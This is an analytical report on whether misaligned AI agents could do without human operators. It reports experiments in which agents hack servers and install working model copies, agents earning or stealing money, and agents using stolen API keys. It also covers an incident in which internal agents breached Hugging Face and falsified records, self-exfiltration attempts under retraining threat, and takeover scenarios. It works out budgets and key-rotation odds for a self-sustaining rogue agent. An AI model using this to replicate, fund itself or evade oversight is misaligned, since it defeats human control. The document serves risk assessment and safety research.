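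UK AISI's 2025 benchmark RepliBench tests these skills in four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. In some tasks, an agent has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

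The best models of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep access to the machine. This is a little surprising, because installing software is much closer to a model's usual work than passing a bank's identity check. But AISI's tasks simplify the real steps, and a simplified bank may be far easier to fool than a real one.

The scoring can also overstate the models' abilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 RepliBench task families when one success in ten attempts was enough. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also tests each skill separately, and an agent with a 60 percent chance at each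 of the four stages would get through all of them only 13 percent of the time.

### Copying a model onto hacked servers

Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, combined several of the stages. With a single prompt, they instructed an agent to break into a server, take the login details it found there, and install a working model along with the scaffold and the prompt. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused.

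| Model running the agent | Took full control of the server | Transferred the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

All three Claude models could break into the server almost every time, so nearly all the improvement over those nine months was in the copying. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but then couldn't get the copy to respond. This fits AISI's finding that the later stages were the hard ones in 2025, and suggests that they have since become much easier, at least on a machine with no defenses.

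Success rates that leave out refusals make some models look more dangerous than they were. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it cooperated, but it refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all runs was 15 percent. Opus 4.6, by contrast, refused only 4 of 40 times.

A copy could also make further copies. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different kind of flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Air and colleagues stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

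### What the researchers had arranged

The agents found the flaws, broke in, and chose how to transfer and set up the model. The researchers had already done the rest:

- They wrote the goal into the prompt and turned off requests for permission.
- They provided a starting machine that held the weights.
- They gave the agent the address of each target.
- They built each target with one simple flaw and no defenses, and stored login details in it where real web applications rarely keep them.
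- They made sure that each target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, which for the larger Qwen model meant room for about 119 gigabytes of weights.

They had also rented the machines in all four countries, so the agents never had to pass an identity check or pay a bill, and nobody tried to remove them.

Whether a population of copies grows or dies out depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infections:

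new copies per copy = attempts × success rate

The population grows if the result is above 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 percent, each copy would need slightly more than three attempts. At the third link of a chain, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 of 94 cooperative runs, so each copy would need about 16 attempts. If refusals count as failures, the figure rises to 70, because copies at that link refused 327 of 421 times.

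Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with the right hardware would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test whether an agent could do it. If a failed attempt uses up its target, an agent would need 16 such servers for each working copy. Time may be less of a constraint. A successful copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 16 attempts could fit into a day, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

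The Claude and GPT agents in these experiments had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead of copying themselves. If a system's aim comes from its training, another developer's weights won't contain it. The system would have to write the aim down as instructions for a successor that might refuse them and would probably be less capable. In Palisade's tests, the aim was in the prompt from the beginning, so each copy could pass it on.

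### Rogue replication

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of what it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

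That choice looks reasonable given Palisade's results. Palisade didn't train any model to replicate, and Claude's success rate still rose from 6 to 81 percent between releases, presumably because the models got better at long technical tasks in general. But a general test wouldn't show whether an agent can get past a bank's checks.

Anthropic and OpenAI also gave self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously. A 2024 version reduced this to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Much of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured came after OpenAI's change.

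For METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. A rogue agent inside one of these companies might not need customers or a false identity, but its developer could switch it off.

There is little sign so far that models try to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Researchers have produced attempts under special conditions. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.

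Another study found that more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. Making extra copies is a sensible way to keep the service running, so an attempt to do so isn't good evidence that the agent values its own survival.

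### Earnings in a simulated business

Several experiments have tested whether agents can earn money, and the best results come from a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It has to find and haggle with suppliers, restock the machine, deal with complaints and pay a fee of $2 a day. The run ends if it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

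Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the earnings of newer models with the fees for using them. The average run with GPT-6 Astra ended with $15,515 and cost $810. GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428 for $104, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached $9,235 for $476. Excluding the initial $500, GPT-6 Sol earned about 134 times what it cost to run, and the other two each earned about 18 times their cost.

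Some of the agents made money dishonestly. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied, so dishonesty doesn't seem necessary for success in this simulation.

These earnings show that a model can run a small business coherently over thousands of messages. They are weak evidence of what it could earn from real customers, because the simulated customers buy according to the season, the weather, the day of the week and the price.

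### Earnings from real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested the same business in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which Claudius, an agent running on Claude, sold snacks and merchandise to Anthropic's staff. Claudius lost money in the first phase. With newer models and better tools, it rarely had a loss-making week by the end of 2025, when it was running vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

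Much of the improvement came from making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The executive cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it also tripled refunds. It approved Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

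The sums were small. In one message, the executive reported revenue of $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000, and miscalculated the shortfall by more than $60. Anthropic's account doesn't compare profits with the cost of running the models. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad decisions, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids.

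Customers who set out to exploit the agent did much better than Anthropic's staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine and talked it into giving away its entire stock. Part of what happened at Anthropic seems to be that customers got bored with exploiting the agent, but a business that has to support itself can't count on that.

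Andon Labs' larger businesses have lost money. Its founders leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited after about five months and found that $60,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of the model. That is a loss of about $8,000 a month, although some of the money probably went on opening the shop.

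An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model's fees equal or exceed revenue. Mona's purchasing has been erratic. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes orders of 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

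A shop with rent and wages is harder to run profitably than a vending machine, and many shops run by people also lose money in their first year. Online businesses avoid those costs but still need buyers. An agent called Tally started with $100 and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. In *Week 2*, Tally (2026) reported that after two weeks it had completed every scheduled work session but had earned nothing and spent none of the $100.

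### Money an agent could keep

Even a profitable agent may have no money of its own. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to make payments, so that a person would check each purchase. Luna could spend money, but it used a company card that Andon Labs could cancel. None of these experiments left an agent with money that its sponsor couldn't take back.

An AI agent could hold cryptocurrency more easily than ordinary money, because a wallet doesn't require a bank. In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts that had no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, and their attacks would have yielded $3,694. They attacked a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost money.

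GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. Each contract cost only about $1.22 to examine, but nearly all of the spending went on contracts in which the agent found nothing. Because the margin is so thin, the profit depends heavily on the price of the model. At half the price, the same search would have made a profit of $1,956, about nine times as much. But other people and agents can run the same search, and only the first to exploit a flaw gets the money.

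An agent also has to make sure the money reaches its own wallet. JadePuffer's ransom note may have directed the victim's payment to a stranger.

### A monthly budget

A rough budget shows how much an agent would need to earn. In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, an older GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour. They put the rent for a pair of newer H100s, which the larger Qwen model needs, at $5 to $8 an hour. For models that run on a developer's servers, the Vending-Bench fees can be used to estimate the cost. Suppose an agent does as much work every day as in one simulated year of Vending-Bench, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

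The agent would have other expenses, such as storage, internet domains and phone numbers, and it would lose some income to fees, fraud and frozen accounts. The income it needs is:

income needed = (model cost + other costs) ÷ (1 − share of income lost)

The table assumes a 30-day month, $320 of other costs and a loss of one-fifth of income. These last two figures are only illustrations.

| How the agent runs | Model cost per month | Income needed per month |
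|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model on one A100 | $720–1,440 | $1,300–2,200 |
| Larger Qwen model on two H100s | $3,600–5,760 | $4,900–7,600 |
| A still larger model on eight H100s | $14,400–23,040 | $18,400–29,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol through an account | $3,120 | $4,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 through an account | $14,280 | $18,250 |

At the middle of the range, the larger Qwen model needs $6,250 a month. GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending machine made about $1,250 a month before model fees, so an agent using Qwen would need five machines that did equally well to cover this cost, and it would probably run them worse than Astra did. An honest business might need much less computing, since a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol cost only $104. But an agent that pays by use depends on a company that can close its account, and renting a server instead means paying for every hour, including idle ones, although several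 agents could share the server.

Crime could cover these costs much more easily. A ransom payment of $75,000, the lowest demand in the 2025 extortion campaign, would keep the larger Qwen model running for a year. Hacking can also earn money legally through bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. One of the attackers in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the same attacker had extorted, enough in total to run the model for about a month.

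The budget is therefore small by the standards of cybercrime but well beyond what agents have shown they can earn honestly from real customers. To grow, an agent would also need a surplus. If the larger Qwen model took in $1,000 a month more than it needed and kept four-fifths of that, it would need almost six months to save one month's rent for a second pair of H100s at the middle price ($4,680).

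### Running on a stolen key

An agent with stolen access doesn't have to pay for the model. In the same report, Anthropic describes suspected members of ShinyHunters who stole a target's keys to AI services from the target's software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

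Anthropic doesn't say how much their usage was worth. At the rate assumed for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks of use would cost almost $10,000. The stolen key would reduce the agent's model bill for that month from $14,280 to $4,284, and the income it needs from $18,250 to $5,755. If the agent always had a working key, it would need only $400 a month for its other costs. That would take about 17 keys a year if each lasted three weeks.

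Those keys would have to overlap, because an agent whose only key stops working can't look for another. Suppose each key has a 1 in 21 chance of being cancelled on any given day, independently of the others. With a single key, the agent would last three weeks on average. If it always held a spare and replaced any lost key within a day, it would lose both on the same day about once in 441 days.

Assuming that accounts are closed independently of one another favors the agent, because one developer can close every account that shows the same pattern of activity. The rightful owner may also notice the bill, especially if the agent uses the account heavily. An agent that uses little could stay hidden for longer but would get less done. Stolen access is probably better suited to starting an operation than to sustaining one, unless the agent uses the time to set up a model on a server it controls.

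Taking over servers would also avoid the rent. The OpenAI agents did this on a small scale with a sandbox that somebody else was renting, though their model never ran there. A model running at full capacity on someone else's GPUs is harder to overlook than a few stored files. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual GPU use among the signs a defender could look for, but note that both are routine at companies that work with AI.

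### Getting people to help

Agents have already hired people. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent hiring a barista for the Stockholm café posted the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop in San Francisco. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to accept.

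Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. This protects them from Luna's mistakes, but it also makes the test easier for Luna, since a candidate who looks into the job finds a real company. An agent on its own would need someone else's company, a fake one, or workers who don't ask who employs them. Claudius once offered an Anthropic employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and backed off when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

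Andon Labs is also involved in how Luna manages the staff. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that after one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that the experiment showed how hard it is for agents to act without a direct prompt.

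Opening accounts has been a bigger problem than finding workers. Two of Tally's business ideas needed its human owner to set up an account, and the owner never did. GTG-20006's agents registered domains themselves, but they worked for a group that could presumably supply the accounts and the money. The easiest way past an identity check may be for a person to pass it before the agent starts. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone, banking and computing. An agent deployed this way wouldn't need to deceive a bank, because the account would already exist in its owner's name.

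The evidence is weakest on moving money. People made purchases for Claudius, but they worked on the experiment and knew what they were buying. Their help doesn't show whether an agent could persuade a stranger to receive stolen funds and pass them on, though criminals routinely find people to do this.

People who work for an agent also use their own judgment. One of the clerks in San Francisco sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. In Stockholm, the staff told Mona that the café had no stove. When Mona suggested cooking eggs in the high-speed oven instead, they said the eggs would probably explode. Hired people can catch an agent's errors as well as do its physical work, but employees this attentive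 might also notice if the business were a cover for a crime.

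## Which human contributions a misaligned system could replace

Together, these attacks, tests and experiments involve all seven contributions people make when they misuse AI. The table compares the five best-documented cases. "AI" means that an agent supplied the contribution during the operation.

| Contribution | 2025 espionage campaign | JadePuffer | DeepSeek agent | Attack on Hugging Face | UK test | Has an AI supplied it? |
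|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | People | Person; AI chose some databases | Person set the purpose; AI chose targets | OpenAI set the purpose; AI chose the target | UK AISI set the purpose; AI chose the target | Targets, yes; a harmful purpose of its own, no |
| Decomposition | People and AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | Yes |
| Error-catching | People | AI, for technical errors | AI, for technical errors | AI, for technical errors | AI, for technical errors | Where something visibly fails |
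| Getting past refusals | People | Unknown | Person, by choosing the model | OpenAI and AI | UK AISI and AI | Partly |
| Infrastructure | People | Person | Person | OpenAI; AI took some more | UK AISI; AI opened some accounts | Partly |
| Money | People | Person | Person | OpenAI | UK AISI | Only in small experiments |
| Persistence | People | AI within a session | AI, for one session | AI, while OpenAI kept agents running | AI, with encouragement | For days, on someone else's computers |

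Some of these entries are inferences. For example, Sysdig never saw what JadePuffer's operator told the agent, so the agent may have had more help with planning than its commands show. The table also leaves out work people did in advance, such as training the models and writing the scaffolds.

### What could take the operator's place

A system with no human operator could do the operator's work itself or manage without it. It could also already have what it needs through its deployment, or get it from others.

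There is strong evidence that a misaligned system can do harm without a harmful purpose, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack and the UK test were trying to complete ordinary assignments. It is less clear that a harmless purpose could drive a long campaign. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI systems that support themselves, gives a reason to think it could. An agent with almost any long-term objective has an incentive to protect its computing, money, credentials and copies, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. The OpenAI agents collected many credentials, but as the essay acknowledges, they didn't copy their weights or look for computing to replace OpenAI's. Outside special experiments, nobody has documented an AI system that adopted a harmful purpose of its own and pursued it for long.

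Decomposition is the human contribution that AI systems can most clearly supply themselves, though they have only recently become able to do so. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, written soon after the 2025 espionage campaign, describes tests of Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's general instructions into specific commands. Models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more, but they failed almost completely without it. Newer agents have since completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network with no human plan. A misaligned system that still needed a better scaffold could download a public one.

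An agent can also catch its own errors when something visibly fails, but there is only weak evidence that it can catch errors that only someone who understands the task's purpose would notice. Adding a second AI to check the work may help less than expected. When Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the Hugging Face attack, one copy overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. The copies also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

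A misaligned system could mostly do without a human to talk it past refusals, and Mythos 5 made its own excuses, but a model can become reluctant again partway through a job. In one conversation that Cisco Talos recovered, a model agreed to confirm certain flaws without changing anything, then refused to modify a live system, whether or not the owner was offering a bug bounty. An agent with similar training might stop at the same point, with no human there to persuade it to continue.

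An agent's deployment often provides infrastructure. The evidence is strong that agents will use the infrastructure they have and take more, because the OpenAI agents did both on real networks. The evidence that agents will move the model itself is weaker. Palisade's agents installed working copies on servers they had hacked, but the researchers had prepared those servers.

An agent needs no money of its own while its sponsor pays the bills. The evidence that it could pay them itself is weaker than the evidence for any of the other six contributions, because agents have earned little from real customers. Crime might be an easier source of income. One operator in the Talos study took over other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once, and payment records confirm that the scheme earned something. It needed no customers, bank or negotiation with victims,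 which would suit an agent. However, Talos couldn't establish that AI was used to build the mining system, so the case shows a possible source of income but doesn't show that an agent has earned money this way.

Agents have shown one kind of persistence many times, which is continuing after a setback, but they have relied on people to start their successors after a run ends. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, notes that the agents' projects lasted several agent "lifetimes". OpenAI had launched each of those agents for its own reasons, and no agent has kept itself going for months without a sponsor.

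### The problem of combination

No system has supplied all seven contributions together. The attack on Hugging Face came closest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts that published a brief on the attack in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he says that the three conditions for losing control of AI "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

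That is a fair description of the danger, but OpenAI supplied much of the environment. A system acting alone would have had to set up its own environment while also doing everything the agents did in July.

Testing each stage separately also doesn't show whether a system could get from one stage to the next. Palisade's agents started with a model's weights, Vending-Bench's agents started with $500, and agents in the UK's simulated networks started with access to a machine inside the network. A system acting alone would have to obtain what it needed for each stage using the results of the previous one. The tests also use different models. GPT-6 Astra can run a simulated vending machine at a profit, and Claude Opus 4.6 can install a model on a hacked server, but this doesn't show that either could do both.

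It is tempting to fill the gap by multiplying. Suppose an agent has to find a server, install a copy of itself, earn enough to pay the rent and avoid detection, and that in separate tests it succeeds at each of these 80 percent of the time. If the results are independent, the chance of succeeding at all four is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41 percent

The true figure could be much higher. If the agent fails only when it loses track of its plan, and then fails every test, the same 20 runs in 100 would account for all the failures. The other 80 would pass every test, so the chance of complete success would be 80 percent.

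It could also be much lower. The four tasks may compete, so that an agent that works hard enough to pay its rent attracts attention, while one that stays quiet runs out of money. If each failed run fails at just one task, 20 runs fail at the first task, a different 20 at the second, and so on. Only 20 runs in 100 succeed at everything. In general:

1 − (sum of the failure rates) ≤ chance of complete success ≤ lowest success rate

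The four separate results are compatible with any figure from 20 to 80 percent, and only a test of all four tasks together could narrow the range. Technical skills probably rise and fall together, as Claude's progress at copying models suggests. Earning money and staying hidden are more likely to conflict.

Any of these figures would also fall over time. Unless it could replace what it lost, an agent with a 99 percent chance of keeping everything it needs each day would have a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 days and less than a 3 percent chance of lasting a year (0.99³⁶⁵). The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

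On the other hand, an agent can gain several of these contributions at once. An administrator's password at a large company might give it an account in good standing and servers that someone else pays for. The seven contributions are therefore not necessarily seven separate obstacles, especially for a system that starts inside the company.

### How a misaligned system's position differs from a criminal's

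A misaligned system's greatest advantage over a criminal is probably that it starts inside an organization. An agent inside an AI company might even be close to things no ordinary criminal can get, such as huge amounts of computing power and future models.

A system may also be able to work with many copies of itself. Human criminals have to recruit accomplices, who want a share of the money and might talk to the police. Many of the OpenAI agents helped one another without being paid, and organizing them took little time. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator. However, copies tend to make the same mistakes, as the OpenAI agents did about the scorer.

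A criminal has to hide an operation's purpose from the model, while a misaligned system has to hide it from the people who run the model. That could be harder, because a developer may be able to read the system's reasoning, whereas police can't read a suspect's. The OpenAI agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they made no apparent attempt to disguise their recorded reasoning. One agent questioned whether its reasoning was logged at all.

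But people who can watch a system may still fail to stop it, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. OpenAI maintains that the protections on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but those protections weren't in place for this test. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

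An AI system also has no legal identity or body, so it can't sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, or attend a meeting in person. AI can help fake some of this. CSIS describes North Korean operatives who got remote jobs at Western technology companies by using AI to invent personas and disguise their faces in video interviews. Some used coding assistants to hold three or four jobs at once. An agent could use the same tools, but the operatives were real people who could improvise when an employer asked for something unexpected.

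One willing person could remove much of this obstacle. The Hyperdimensional essay reports encounters with people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release self-supporting agents deliberately. Such a person could set up the accounts, fund the first month and then leave. The essay proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier so that banks and cloud companies could shut out agents that commit crimes, but it acknowledges that nobody is close to building such a system.

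A criminal who loses a server still has the skills, contacts and motive to start again, but a system that runs only on its developer's computers can lose everything at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of it, and even the outside investigators couldn't question the model. A system that escaped and paid for its own computing would have to keep earning money for as long as it ran, whereas a criminal can retire after one large theft.

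### The view that only intent is missing

These differences affect how much misuse can show about AI acting alone. On one view, it shows nearly everything except intent. Cisco Talos came close to this view after the Hugging Face attack, when it wrote that "The capabilities exist; the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". Talos expected criminals to supply the intent, so it was using an attack without a malicious operator to predict misuse. The argument also works in reverse, because if criminals add little besides a purpose, a system that already had a harmful purpose could do most of what they do.

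Considerable evidence suggests that the operator may now need to contribute as little as a one-sentence prompt. Hephaestus could run attacks unattended, and Palisade's chain of copies started from a single prompt that anyone, including another AI system, could have written. People have also put much of their expertise into public scaffolds and written playbooks, which an agent can use without their help.

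The best reply is that intent also guides an operation after it starts. Someone who wants a ransom has a reason to ask whether the data is recoverable, and someone who wants a particular secret can recognize a worthless document. JadePuffer's agent had an instruction, but apparently nobody with a stake in the result, and it threw away the key needed to recover the data. Talos's slogan is also hard to reconcile with its own finding about operators' skill, which would hardly matter if models lacked only intent.

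This reply is persuasive for extortion or espionage, where success depends on getting something specific. It is less persuasive for an agent whose only goal is access to more computers. That agent would learn whether it had succeeded by trying to use them, and agents handle that kind of feedback well.

### The view that human direction decides

Critics of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Paganini (2025) argued in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons* that people "made every strategic decision", including whom to target and how far to escalate. Paganini mistakenly described the campaign as simulated and the model as specially trained for attacks, but was right that people had chosen the targets and approved the major steps. CSIS agreed in 2026 that human operators "remain central to directing and validating AI outputs". It considered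 the espionage campaign less typical than the breach of the Mexican agencies, in which one person directed every stage.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the most authoritative support for this view. It concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

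The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on agents being bad at hacking. An agent can carry out a thousand steps competently and still attack the wrong company, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Some writers extend the argument to the Hugging Face attack. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel drew attention away from the company's liability by treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) likewise calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. On this account, people were still decisive because they chose to run thousands of capable agents with weak containment.

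But people can be responsible for an attack without directing it, for example if they fail to contain the system that carries it out. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The better reply to Paganini and CSIS is that people's control over strategic decisions in 2025 doesn't show that only people could make them. Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox, whom AI Risk Explorer quotes, agreed that human reasoning had controlled the key decisions in the espionage campaign, but expected machines to take them over soon. Eight months after the campaign became public, agents chose Hugging Face on their own. The newest models' results on long attacks have also made the February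 report out of date.

Forecasts based on this view have also been too cautious. According to AI Risk Explorer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. Google reported a fully automated attack in November 2026, though it left obvious traces and so may not count as advanced. The critics' argument still applies to attacks that need good judgment about what is worth taking, but it gives little reassurance about an agent that does damage while pursuing something worthless.

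### The view that misuse understates the risk

People who misuse AI mostly use models that companies have released with safeguards of their choosing. Misuse may therefore reveal only the capabilities that developers make available. In the spring of 2026, CSIS noted that Claude Mythos Preview had produced working attack code in 72.4 percent of attempts in testing, but that only a select group of companies could use the model. CSIS concluded that there was a significant gap between what was possible in a laboratory and what attackers were using.

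A misaligned system could be a model that criminals cannot yet use. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards, which no outside criminal could have had access to. If developers keep their most capable systems in-house for months before release, those systems have more ability and better access than the models criminals are known to have used.

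Cotra comes closest to this view, but does not compare the attack with misuse. At the end of August 2026, Cotra predicted that the leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. The operation might then compromise the systems meant to detect it. The company would continue to supply computing power and build better models, which the agents could try to recruit. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gradually gain control of it, and then of much that governments and armies had come to depend on.

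Cotra writes that the July attack "feels like" more than half the distance from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it concerns the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness as much as their skill. The prediction about hidden operations is more specific and can reasonably be checked in February 2027, although a successful hidden operation might go unnoticed.

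One objection is that misuse isn't always so restricted. The Zhuhai hacker used a permissive model, the Spanish-speaking operator switched to an uncensored one, and others used stolen keys. Released models also catch up with unreleased ones. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI already sold to the public, though without its usual filters.

A more serious objection is that the scenario depends on secrecy, and the July agents made little attempt to hide from people. Cotra agrees that they weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had set out to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The agents' falsified results slightly support this, since Wijk and colleagues can't rule out having missed subtler falsifications. But deceiving an investigator who reads one transcript is much easier than deceiving a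 whole company for months.

The UN panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable, because safeguards designed today may not work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. Ordinary criminals also test safeguards, but from outside and usually without seeing how the safeguards work, so evidence from misuse probably understates the risk that a misaligned system would evade them.

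### Which operations come to light

All three views rely on operations that someone noticed and chose to publish, which can distort the apparent division of labor between humans and AI. Suppose attackers run 1,000 operations, of which 100 are highly automated. Unattended agents leave more traces, so investigators catch 30 percent of the automated operations but only 5 percent of the others. They then publish a third of the automated cases they catch, because those are striking, and one in 15 of the rest. Ten of the 13 published cases would be highly automated, compared with 100 of the 1,000 operations.

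| | Highly automated | Mostly human-run | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Caught | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Published | 10 | 3 | 77% |

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. Unit 42 learned about the Zhuhai hacker because an agent shared the wrong folder and nobody corrected it. If the operator had been more careful, there would have been no report, and the record would contain one fewer example of an agent choosing its own targets. Operators who check their agents' work are therefore likely to be missing from the record, which makes catching errors look like a rarer and less useful human contribution than it is.

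Published cases could also understate how much attackers have automated, because the most automated attackers may run private models on their own machines, where no AI company can see them. AI Risk Explorer raises the possibility that the 2025 espionage campaign was one of many and that the others used Chinese or open-weight models. If so, Anthropic caught the group that happened to use Claude.

Selection only slightly weakens the evidence of what agents can do, but it strongly affects claims about how often they succeed or need help.

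Reports of incidents without a malicious operator are filtered differently, because the company whose agents misbehaved usually holds the evidence and outside investigators depend on its cooperation. The UN panel notes that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

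Their transcripts were also selected in a way that makes the agents look worse on average than they were. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. About 1,200 agents used it, out of tens of thousands launched, which is 6 percent if OpenAI launched 20,000 and less if it launched more. This doesn't show that the others would have refused to join, because many of them may have had solvable tasks or never come across the board.

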